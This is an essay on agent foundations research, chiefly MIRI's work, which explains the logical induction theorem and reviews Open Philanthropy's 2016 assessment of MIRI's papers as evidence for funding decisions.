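# Agent foundations' research record as evidence for funding decisions

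## What agent foundations research is and what its funders want to know

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on idealised agents. It aims to provide the basic theory that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people want them to, currently lacks. An agent here is anything that has something like beliefs about the world and picks actions to bring about some outcome. A person is an agent, as arguably is a chess program, and perhaps a future machine far more capable than either. Researchers want to know what it means for an agent to believe, decide and keep pursuing its goals when it is smaller than the world it reasons about and never has time to think everything through. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did most of the early work.

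Funders of this research have to decide whether to give more money to a small group that has worked for years and has only a few papers to show. That record is consistent with slow progress on a very hard problem, but also with no progress at all. Researchers face the same difficulty. A sympathetic reader commented on Alex Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations*, a plan Altair posted after about a year of independent work: "how would we know if we were making real progress?" A funder following Altair's schedule would make several grants before there was much to read. He had nothing notable to report from that first year and thought the next might go the same way. He expected to have something he could write up as a paper by the end of the third year, and hoped for a substantial body of results, possibly negative ones, by the end of the sixth.

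### The problems

The name covers two overlapping lists of problems. One comes from the research agenda that Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, wrote for MIRI. Its largest part concerns how to design an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, and it divides into four topics:

- realistic world-models, the study of agents that learn and act inside a physical world;
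- decision theory, the study of idealised procedures for choosing;
- logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about claims that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had the computation to settle, such as whether some enormous number is prime;
- "Vingean reflection", the study of how a reasoner can reach reliable conclusions about an agent more intelligent than itself, such as its own successor.

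MIRI released the agenda in December 2014. According to an update to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI added the words "Agent Foundations" to the title in 2016 to distinguish the agenda from a second one it was about to start.

*Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Abram Demski, 2024) gives a plain example of the questions on this list: when can one intelligence trust another? If an AI system rewrites itself or builds a cleverer system, under what conditions will the properties that made it safe survive the change? Copying those properties is the easier part of the problem. The system cannot predict in detail what a cleverer successor will do (if it could, the successor would not be cleverer), so it has to trust the successor on general grounds, such as an understanding of its goals. People deciding whether to trust an AI system are in the same position, and Demski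 wants results for both cases.

The other list is called embedded agency. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, describes its subject as reasoning systems that have no crisp boundary with their environment, are smaller than it, must reason about themselves, and may have parts that work at cross purposes. Most of this was already in the 2014 agenda; the main addition is the danger of parts that work against the whole. An older theory shows why the missing boundary matters. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that receives one bit at a time from its environment and has to predict the bits that follow. The learner considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and is scored on its predictions. The theory assumes that the learner is outside the world and observes it through a single channel.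 A real machine is part of the world that runs it, so it should consider only worlds that contain it. Soares and Fallenstein could not say what that set of worlds is, or what it would mean for one of them to be simpler than another, and they listed this as an open problem.

Soares and Fallenstein argue for doing theory first by analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution as a search through a tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but Soares and Fallenstein hold that one could hardly justify confidence in a practical chess program without the idea of it. They wanted to do for intelligence in general what Shannon did for chess. They concede that in many fields the application came before the theory, but claim that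 some of the theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people.

### Between mathematics and science

Agent foundations is preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on its basic concepts, its problems or what would count as a solution. Altair wants to define optimisation, among other things, and describes it as steering a system's state into a smaller region of the possible states. He keeps a list of cases that any definition has to handle sensibly, including evolution, human beings, a ball rolling down a hill, and a bottle cap that keeps the water in a bottle. A mathematician can prove theorems about "optimisers" before anyone has settled whether the bottle cap is one, but it will be unclear what the theorems are about.

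MIRI calls the remedy deconfusion, which means making a muddled question clear enough to work on. Nate Soares illustrates it with his own confusion about infinity. At ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. By twenty, he was no longer confused. He was no better a mathematician than the best of 1700, who were as confused as he had been at ten, but later mathematicians had worked out coherent concepts that he could learn. Demski notes in *Deconfusion* that the word can apply to any domain, though it usually refers to this branch of alignment research.

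How a funder reads MIRI's record depends heavily on the concept of deconfusion. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member quoted by Nate Soares, wrote that without it MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". Soares also acknowledges that the evidence for successful deconfusion consisted mostly of abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. The infinity example suggests one outside check, since a real gain in clarity should pass to people who did not produce it. Altair adopts a version of this check, saying that if he can never convince others that he understands a concept, he may still be wrong about it. The check is less reliable when those others are not independent, and in a field this small many of them will be friends.

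In a later essay, *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Altair tries to explain why outsiders find the work so hard to classify. A scientist starts with an observed phenomenon, looks for a theory that explains it, and tests the theory's predictions. A mathematician derives theorems from axioms, whether or not they describe anything real. Altair is trying to understand real-world agents by almost purely mathematical means, and he does not yet know which mathematical objects are the right ones. He sees no use for experiments because the powerful agents he cares about do not exist, building one to study it would be reckless, and current AI models, in his view, do not show the phenomenon. His example is the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out in 1936. Altair supposes that Turing did not get past any obstacle by running an experiment.

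A long reply beneath the essay disputes nearly all of this. People are agents to some degree, and so are current AI models, which anyone can test cheaply. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the critic asks why anyone should believe it about superintelligence. The critic also suspects that computation is a rare case of an intuitive notion that happened to have a neat formal core, and that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything. Another commenter objects that thought experiments and pure reasoning gave us relativity, information theory and the Turing machine, and that the few successes of this kind may outweigh all the failures. The critic replies that physicists then checked their ideas.

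The critic has the stronger argument about current models. Altair's own research agenda includes the problem of how to tell whether a given machine-learning system contains an optimiser or an agent, and a good answer should be testable on existing systems. That doesn't mean he should be running experiments now, before he has definitions to test. But while a funder can ask a competent mathematician to check the proofs, nobody can yet check, by proof or by experiment, whether the definitions in them capture what matters about agents.

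### What "does it deliver?" runs together

Funders who ask whether this research delivers are asking at least four things at once, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Is there output? One counts papers, theorems and definitions. The count fails when a group withholds its work, as MIRI did by default from 2018.
2. Is the output technically good? Outside experts can judge this, and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, asked some to do so for MIRI's papers in 2016.
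3. Does it advance the group's own agenda? One compares the results with the problems the group set itself beforehand.
4. Does it reduce risk from AI? Here one needs a believable story in which the people who build advanced systems use the work, and get it in time.

These are easy to confuse. When Nate Soares listed MIRI's conceptual contributions in 2018, he included both logical induction, a mathematical result about logical uncertainty, and today's understanding that accidents with AI are an important risk. A referee can assess the mathematics, but the second item is a claim about MIRI's influence on people's views, which is not evidence about the quality of its theorems. Even for logical induction, Soares claimed only modest progress on the agenda. He called it "not a full answer" to how probabilistic reasoning about mathematics works, though it felt to him like an interesting hint.

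A funder can value research and still stop paying for it, as MIRI did with its own Agent Foundations team. MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the team would leave at the end of the month. It credited the team with "some stellar work over the years", but said that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, had become "increasingly pessimistic" that this type of work would yield significant results in the time available, given how fast AI was advancing. The praise is weak evidence, since organisations tend to be kind about people they are letting go. The pessimism deserves more weight, because it came from the two people who had sponsored the team and had every reason to hope it would succeed. But their pessimism was about timing, so a funder who expects superintelligence decades from now could agree with MIRI about the quality of the work and keep paying for it.

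Two people who still do the work share much of the pessimism, though neither had anything to gain by admitting this to a prospective donor. Jeremy Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. He thinks the same of most technical safety work, and he generally ranks efforts to delay or stop the race towards superintelligence higher. Altair thought one more person would do more good slowing AI down than joining his field, but he stayed in it because theory is what he is best at.

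### Who has done the work

According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, agent foundations became the organisation's focus in 2013, after some years spent mainly on building communities of people concerned with existential risk. In July 2016, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on the alignment of advanced machine-learning systems, and said that it would take about half of the researchers' time. From 2017 to 2020 MIRI's main effort went into an engineering-heavy programme whose results it mostly kept private, and after several more years of looking for a direction it put policy and communications first. The theorists continued their work throughout, but an average of MIRI's theoretical results over the eleven years from 2013 to 2024 includes a good deal of time that most of the organisation spent on other things.

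By then some of the field had moved outside MIRI. Altair had worked independently since the start of 2022, and so did John Wentworth, who was developing his natural abstractions programme. When MIRI let its team go, the members also became independent, with no new institution to join. Demski reported in August 2024 that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had opened an account on Patreon, where readers pledge small monthly sums. A commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level then on offer to make up a salary. In the discussion under MIRI's newsletter, someone who had tried to help said that a new umbrella body, AFFINE, had applied for a grant for several former MIRI researchers and got relatively little. MIRI's leaders still saw some value in the research, but a commenter from MIRI explained in the same discussion that they lacked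 "enough aggregate hope" in it to keep supporting it. He himself considered its existence a net good.

Some researchers stayed after others left. Longterm Wiki's copy of MIRI's staff page, which dates from March 2026 or later, still lists Benya Fallenstein, who co-wrote the 2014 agenda, and Sam Eisenstat under research.

In June 2026, Clark reported in *Import AI 461* that a nonprofit called Sequent had launched, bringing together researchers from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that works on the theory of how neural networks learn. Sequent soon changed its name to Resolution. Gillen announced that its new agent foundations team consists of himself, Demski, Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, and will continue in the spirit of the MIRI team. Its first projects concern what concepts are, when trust is legitimate, and better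 foundations for game theory. The team also wants to find out whether AI can speed up the research, though Gillen isn't sure how much it will help.

The team is a small part of Resolution, which aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders note that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how the most advanced AI systems work. They hope to do so by pursuing many lines of research together and automating as much of the work as they can. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and the need for computing power. Coefficient Giving is currently Resolution's only funder. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it spent several years trying to decide what MIRI's theoretical work was worth, and it now funds several of the same people through Resolution. The grant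 is for the whole portfolio, so it is weak evidence of what Coefficient Giving thinks of agent foundations in particular.

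## Logical induction: a theorem about reasoning with limited computation

MIRI's best-known theorem concerns logical uncertainty, one of the four topics on its 2014 agenda. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. It shows that any reasoner meeting one simple condition has many properties that philosophers and logicians had wanted for decades.

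### The problem

Someone who knows which program a computer is running can still be unsure what it will print, either because she doesn't know the input or because she hasn't had time to work out the answer. Probability theory handles the first kind of uncertainty well but doesn't allow for the second, which is called logical uncertainty.

The trouble comes from a basic law of probability which says that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in logic any statement implies a mathematical truth. A reasoner who obeys the law must then be as sure of that digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never computed it. By the same argument she must give every provable sentence probability 1. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950.

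In a standard defence of probability theory, Bruno de Finetti argued in 1937 that if your probabilities break its laws, a bookmaker can sell you a set of bets (a "Dutch book") on which you are certain to lose. But a bookmaker who has found a proof that you haven't can do the same to you, so the argument also faults you for not having found the proof. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 called for a weaker standard that a reasoner with limited time could meet. Garrabrant and colleagues made such a standard precise by limiting the bookmaker's computing time as well.

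The hard part of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences is making them sensible before a proof is found. A simple program could eventually give every theorem probability 1 by starting every sentence at 0, searching through all possible proofs, and switching a sentence to 1 when it finds a proof of it. But its probabilities would be useless for any sentence it had not yet proved.

### The criterion

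The solution treats probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence probability 0.5 on some day, anyone may buy or sell its shares at 50 cents that day.

The reasoner receives theorems slowly from an outside source. On day n, for example, it might receive every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. It must assign probabilities to sentences well before their proofs arrive.

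A trader is a program that reads the prices so far and issues orders to buy and sell. Its computing time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵, so it can run for longer each day but can never carry out an exponentially long search. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot flip it from buying to selling.

Many shares take a very long time to pay out, and some never do, so the definition values a trader's holdings each day by what they could be worth. It considers every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent, by elementary logic, with the theorems so far, and calculates the holdings' value under each. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, never fall below some fixed floor but have no ceiling. Informally, the trader makes unlimited gains while risking a limited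 amount. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

A trader can gain even from shares that never pay out. Suppose φ and ψ are both unprovable, but "φ or ψ" is a theorem. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 together. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, the twenty shares are worth at least $10 under every truth assignment that hasn't been ruled out, because at least one of the two sentences must be true. A market that kept offering those prices would fail the logical induction criterion.

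### A trader who bets on the digits of π

One example uses claims of the form "this digit of π is a 7". A trader could compute the nth digit, because that takes only polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore choose positions using the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the digits are soon much too far out for any trader to compute. The example assumes that one in ten of these digits is a 7 and that no trader can find a pattern in them.

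Suppose the market keeps pricing new claims of this kind at 0.30. A trader that sells a share receives 30 cents and has to pay out $1 only if the digit is a 7. Over a thousand sales, it takes in $300 and pays out about $100, so it gains about 20 cents a share.

The trader still has to limit its risk. If it sold thousands of shares before any had settled, its potential loss would keep growing, because nothing proved so far would rule out every one of those digits being a 7. So it never has more than one share outstanding. Each day it spends a limited time checking whether new theorems have settled its earlier sales, and it sells again only when they have. It also trades smaller amounts as the price approaches 0.10, which keeps its orders continuous. It will lose a finite amount if there is an unlucky run of 7s near the start, but after that its gains grow without limit.

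This trader exploits any market that returns to 0.30 infinitely often. A similar trader exploits any other price that stays above 0.10 by a fixed margin, and another buys when the price is too low. The prices of new claims, each taken on the day the reasoner first has to quote it, must therefore converge to 0.10. Each price will stay near 0.10 until someone has the resources to compute the digit, and then go to 0 or 1.

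The assumption that no trader can find a pattern is strong because it covers even traders who decide when to bet by watching the market's own prices. If a method that took little computation could pick out positions where 7s were more common, a trader would use it to bet on those positions, and the prices there would rise.

### What else follows

The other proofs follow the same plan. If the property failed, one could describe a trader who would profit from the failure, so the market would not be a logical inductor.

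The price of every sentence converges. If it kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. If a theorem's price settled at 0.90, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day at a guaranteed profit of 10 cents.

An algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 was already coherent in the limit. The new result was how early a logical inductor's prices become reasonable. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. One can prove it for any particular input by running the program, but that might take longer than the age of the universe. A logical inductor still learns the pattern, and from some point on it gives high probability to the nth case by day n, however long the proof would take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare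 this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

The probability of a sentence that nobody can disprove never falls to 0. If the sentence's price fell toward 0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it held would grow without limit, and so would their value if the sentence were true.

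Among claims that a logical inductor assigns a probability near 0.80, the proportion that are true settles at about 80 per cent, if it settles at all. It may not settle if, for example, sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit determines whether all the sentences in a block are true or all are false. A sensible reasoner assigns each sentence a probability of 0.50, but looks badly calibrated on most days because the latest block outnumbers all the earlier ones combined.

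Self-trust is the property closest to MIRI's other concerns. If a logical inductor estimates the probability of a claim on the condition that it will later put the claim above 95 per cent, the estimate will be at least about 95 per cent, even if its current unconditional probability is low. This is interesting in a probabilistic reasoner because Kurt Gödel and others showed in the 1930s that formal proof systems cannot have strong forms of self-trust. The theorem goes some way towards answering Demski's question of when one intelligence can trust another, but it is only about a reasoner trusting its own later beliefs. It doesn't cover a successor with a different design, or what a successor would do with its beliefs.

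Part of the evidence for the criterion is that many other desirable properties follow from it. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had proposed for a reasoner of this kind. They designed their algorithm to have only two, computability and resistance to exploitation by fast traders, and ten others followed. The algorithm lacks three of the remaining five: it is not efficient, it cannot direct its own thinking, and it does not become certain of general laws after seeing enough instances. No computable method can combine such certainty with coherence in the limit. It is unclear whether the algorithm has the other two properties. The result would be more impressive if someone else had compiled the list, although most of the properties have earlier, independent advocates. Garrabrant and colleagues also concede that readers may disagree about properties that hold only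 in the limit.

### How the algorithm works

The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any such stream of theorems, so the definition can be satisfied. The construction has two parts that play against each other each day.

One part, the trading firm, combines all the traders into one. A program can list every polynomial-time trader by pairing each possible program with each polynomial time limit and cutting the program off when its time runs out. On day n the firm runs the first n traders on the list, each under every possible whole-dollar budget, and gives less weight to traders further down the list and to larger budgets. These weights shrink fast enough that the firm can never lose more than $2. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because it copies a fixed fraction of that trader's orders.

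The other part is a market maker, which sets the day's prices after receiving the firm's strategy. This looks circular, because the firm's orders also depend on the prices. For example, a sentence that amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents" is true and worth buying if its price is below 50 cents, and false and worth selling otherwise. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance the market. But their orders must change continuously with the price, so between a price where a trader buys and one where it sells, there must be a price where it does neither. A logical inductor's price for sentences like this converges to 50 cents, and ends up so close that no trader can tell which side of 50 cents it is on.

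The market maker uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to price all the sentences at once. According to the theorem, any continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. The map here raises the price of whatever the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell. At a fixed point, the firm can buy only at $1 and sell only at $0, so it cannot profit no matter which sentences turn out to be true. The market maker searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to a fixed point that the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. The firm's total gain therefore stays below $1, so neither the firm nor any trader exploits the market.

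### What it lacks

Nobody could run this algorithm usefully. It searches by brute force, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its runtime "abysmal". They don't state what the runtime is, because it depends on the order in which one lists the traders. The guarantees also hold only from some day onwards, and the theorems don't limit how late that day may be.

Better engineering cannot fully fix the slow convergence. If a computable rule gave, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1, one could determine whether any sentence was provable. One would search for a proof while checking the sentence's price against the rule at smaller and smaller margins. If the sentence were provable, the search would eventually find a proof. Otherwise, the price would settle below $1 and eventually violate the rule. But no program can decide provability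 in arithmetic, so no such rule exists for any logical inductor. Useful rates might still exist for narrower classes of sentences, and the paper leaves open how much extra computing time can speed up convergence.

There is also no way to direct a logical inductor toward a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This matters to MIRI because an agent has to think about the facts that bear on its decision.

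A deeper obstacle to using logical induction in decision theory is that an agent must reason about false suppositions. An agent choosing among three actions has to consider what would happen if its own program produced each of the three outputs. It will produce only one, so the other two suppositions are mathematically false. Mathematicians often reason this way. Before 1994, for example, they could say sensible things about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. A logical inductor may do the same while a claim is still open, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not prove that its answers would be reasonable.

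### Two papers that each solved half

The same researchers had already worked on two of the 17 properties. One is that a reasoner should respect logical relations it has noticed. If a program cannot output both 0 and 1 on the same input, the probabilities the reasoner assigns to those outputs should add up to no more than 1, even before it can run the program. *Inductive Coherence*, a 2016 paper by Garrabrant, Fallenstein and others, dealt with such relations. The other property is that a reasoner should rely on frequencies when it has nothing better, as with the digits of π. Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor worked on this in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, also from 2016. Each paper achieved one property, but the two methods did not combine into a reasoner with both.

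In the market, a different trader handles each half. One trader notices that a sentence costs less than its double negation, so it buys the cheaper one and sells the other without judging whether either is true. Another sells sentences about the digits of π when they are overpriced. Neither needs to know the other's pattern, and the prices have to resist exploitation by both. Garrabrant and colleagues think this is much of the reason the method works. Most methods that pool experts require each expert to predict the world, whereas a trader only has to spot one mistake in the combined prices.

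A reviewer could have been right to give each of the earlier papers a modest mark, as Open Philanthropy's reviewers broadly did in 2016, and still have learned little about what was coming. The value of half a solution depends on whether anyone finds a way to combine it with the other half, which is hard to judge from either paper alone. The team was also changing. According to MIRI, it had hired Garrabrant and Andrew Critch, another of the five authors, only since August 2015, so an assessment of its earlier work on logical uncertainty would have been an assessment of different people.

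Partial results like those in these two modest papers should not change a funder's view much in either direction unless they are clearly more common in productive programmes than in unproductive ones. The two papers are interesting in hindsight because a theorem followed. Programmes that never get anywhere also produce partial results, and nobody has counted how often such results lead to something better.

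I would put more weight on whether an intermediate paper solves an identifiable part of a problem that someone had posed beforehand.

Both papers pass that test. The demand for approximate coherence goes back to Good in 1950, and the one about frequencies at least to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1967.

### Publication, reception and later use

MIRI announced the result during its autumn 2016 fundraiser. When a reader asked whether it would be published, a MIRI representative replied that the paper was on its way to journals. The full version runs to more than 120 pages. A shorter paper appeared in July 2017 at TARK, an academic conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. That paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), gave the criterion and its main consequences.

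MIRI cited discussions on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, and the group mathematics blog *The n-Category Café* as evidence of outside interest. A critic in the comments welcomed the "buzz" but objected that the bloggers were former staff or people already within MIRI's sphere of influence. The objection has some support in the paper, where Garrabrant and colleagues thank Aaronson for comments and credit as an inspiration his earlier argument that any account of logical uncertainty must involve computational complexity. The blog discussions are therefore weak evidence that the result had reached people with no connection to MIRI, though this doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct.

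The MIRI representative also expected the paper to be useful for starting academic collaborations. At least one later theory is consistent with that expectation. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, of whom only Demski came from MIRI, published a theory of bounded inductive rationality that extends the approach from beliefs to decisions. Their agent faces a sequence of decisions, including bets on distant digits of π. It must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to earn rewards, and follow the ones that yield the rewards they predict.

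Ten years after the original paper, logical induction appears in Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on AI safety. Levine discusses programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. It either finds the proof within a given time or doesn't, and Levine offers logical induction as a way for a program to have a degree of confidence in the meantime.

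This is limited uptake by an outsider. Levine explains the criterion in a paragraph and proves nothing new with it. The main theorem in that part of the survey is about FairBot and also comes partly from MIRI, since Fallenstein and Yudkowsky are among its authors. Levine cites a version of FairBot with limited proof length and a recent project that checks such cooperation proofs by machine. He ends with an open problem about how long the proofs have to be. He cites no comparable follow-up to logical induction there.

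### Which of the funder's questions it answers

Logical induction is the clearest evidence of technical quality. Its definitions are exact, its proofs are public, and people outside MIRI had worked on its central problem since at least 1950. It also counts as output, though a count of papers would give it the same weight as either of the two papers that led up to it.

Logical induction partly advanced MIRI's own agenda. MIRI had set a "very ambitious" benchmark of a fully naturalised AIXI by 2020. AIXI is a theoretical ideal agent that adds decision-making to Solomonoff's learner, and a naturalised version would be part of the world it reasons about. MIRI called logical induction a promising step towards this but said it did not know how far the step would take it. A logical inductor can reason about itself, which Solomonoff's learner was not designed to do, but it makes no decisions.

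The theorem provides little evidence about whether the research reduces risk from AI. Garrabrant and colleagues state that logical inductors are not for practical use. They hope engineers will find it easier to build reliable systems if they can relate their shortcuts to an ideal method that provably behaves well, much as some practical machine-learning methods approximate Bayesian inference. They also proposed a test in a narrow domain, which would use only very fast traders, find approximate prices by standard methods, and check whether the result learns logical patterns well. A good result would be the first step from the theorem towards a system that someone might use.

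## Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI, 2016 to 2020

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked qualified outside reviewers to assess the quality of MIRI's mathematics. MIRI already had the logical induction result but had not written it up, so the reviewers saw only weaker papers, including the two that led to it. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 that year, a third of the annual sum it had considered. By the end of 2020 it had awarded MIRI another $14 million or more.

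### How the 2016 review worked

Two programme officers, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey, did most of the investigation. They asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months, and Open Philanthropy lists five:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, on getting a theorem prover (a program that builds and checks proofs) to reason about a proof system like its own;
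- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy on a Bayesian treatment of approximation algorithms;
- *Inductive Coherence*;
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*;
- logical induction, which MIRI presented in person and asked Open Philanthropy to keep confidential.

All but the first concern logical uncertainty.

Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed logical induction. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, especially its relevance to safety, and talked many times with MIRI's staff. At the end, Beckstead, Dewey, the executive director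 Holden Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what the next hire might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano might have worked on, since he had collaborated with MIRI. Both requests were sensible, but they made the sample better evidence about the next hire than about MIRI's progress on its agenda, and Open Philanthropy used it to judge both.

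### What the reviewers concluded

Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewers' opinion of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The notable exception was the HOL paper, whose outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. *Optimal Predictors* got very mixed reviews.

According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisers also estimated that an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce as much work as the whole package represented in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive.

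This estimate covers only the results under review, and Soares counted ten papers on MIRI's technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who donated to MIRI that year, called the comparison "bemusingly unfair". He knew mathematics doctoral students at Oxford and thought the work plausibly matched what some of the most talented of them produce. He thought much of the achievement was in posing the problems precisely, after which solving them was sometimes easy. Steinhardt answered that he and at least some other reviewers cared a lot about that kind of theory-building. For instance, one outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* had asked why the properties studied in the paper were the right ones to want.

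In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) answered each criticism and conceded a good deal. One reviewer wrote that *Asymptotic Convergence* added very little to existing knowledge, and Soares agreed with nearly all of that review. Another found gaps in the proof of the paper's main theorem and could not establish that it was valid, though he suspected the gaps could be fixed. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. The reviewer of the HOL paper admired it but pointed out that nobody had yet tried the method on a program that updates itself, the purpose for which the method was developed.

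The advisers also generally did not believe that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing risk from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its judgment on relevance "particularly tentative". Some advisers thought a version of the research could have significant value, and Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

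Soares replied that he did not expect anyone to build advanced AI out of theorem provers. MIRI used logic because it is the best mathematical tool for describing claims about what a program will do. Soares traced the dispute to two other questions: how hard it is to make a very capable system safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and how much basic research can change which kind of AI arrives first. A referee cannot settle either question by reading a paper on logical uncertainty.

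### Why Open Philanthropy still gave $500,000

MIRI was spending about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy considered a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers, but declined mainly because it doubted the research. It thought one could make a case for any annual figure between zero and $1.5 million, and it chose the amount it felt would best signal its attitude. That amount was close to what it expected to give stronger academic researchers in the field, but it said it did not rate MIRI's research alone that highly.

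Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI money partly because it did not fully trust its own assessment of the research. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and MIRI had been thinking about AI risk for years when hardly anyone else was. Few traditional funders would support the research even if it was better than it looked. Open Philanthropy also hoped that MIRI's newer machine-learning agenda would turn out better.

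Open Philanthropy also had reasons to fund MIRI that had little to do with theorems. MIRI had been writing in depth since 2001 about how to give an AI system the right goals, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. Funding it would probably bring more people into the field. MIRI's senior staff had also given the review a lot of their time, and Open Philanthropy thought it should compensate them. Against this, it believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the whole subject.

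MIRI's research record reduced the size of the grant, but Open Philanthropy still made one because of MIRI's other contributions and its own uncertainty about that record. It said there was a strong chance that it would renew the grant after a year, but that it was unlikely to continue funding MIRI in two or three years unless it saw a stronger case that the research was valuable.

### What MIRI predicted

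Before the papers went out for review, Beckstead asked Soares to predict the reviews. For each paper, Soares estimated how likely outside reviewers were to call it good, middling or bad.

| Paper | Soares's chance of "good" | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | The outside reviewer found it technically impressive |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | Very mixed reviews |
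| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | One reviewer found the problems unexciting, another was "not extremely impressed" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | One reviewer found gaps in the proof, another found little that was new |
| *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* | 40% or more | Open Philanthropy did not have it reviewed |

MIRI argued that reviewers without time for a long exchange would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, their reaction should not change a funder's view much. If Soares's numbers were right and MIRI's programme was productive, the chance that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* would get a "good" was about 74 per cent (0.80 × 0.92, assuming the two outcomes were independent). If an unproductive programme was certain to get the same reception, the likelihood ratio is 0.74 to 1, so the poor reviews of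 these two papers should cut a funder's odds that MIRI was productive by only about a quarter.

The calculation depends on Soares's forecasts, which were uneven. He correctly predicted that these two papers would get a cool reception and that reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* would complain that it ignored standard simplifications. But he gave the HOL paper one of the lowest chances, and it did best. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone said the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* was incorrect, but one reviewer came close to saying so.

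Someone may also predict bad reviews because he knows the papers are slight, and Soares did think this, at least of each paper by itself. He later said that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week. MIRI's interest was in the conflict between the two papers' methods, and Soares had counted the pair as a single result. He and the reviewers therefore mostly agreed about the papers but disagreed about how much one could learn about MIRI from the pair.

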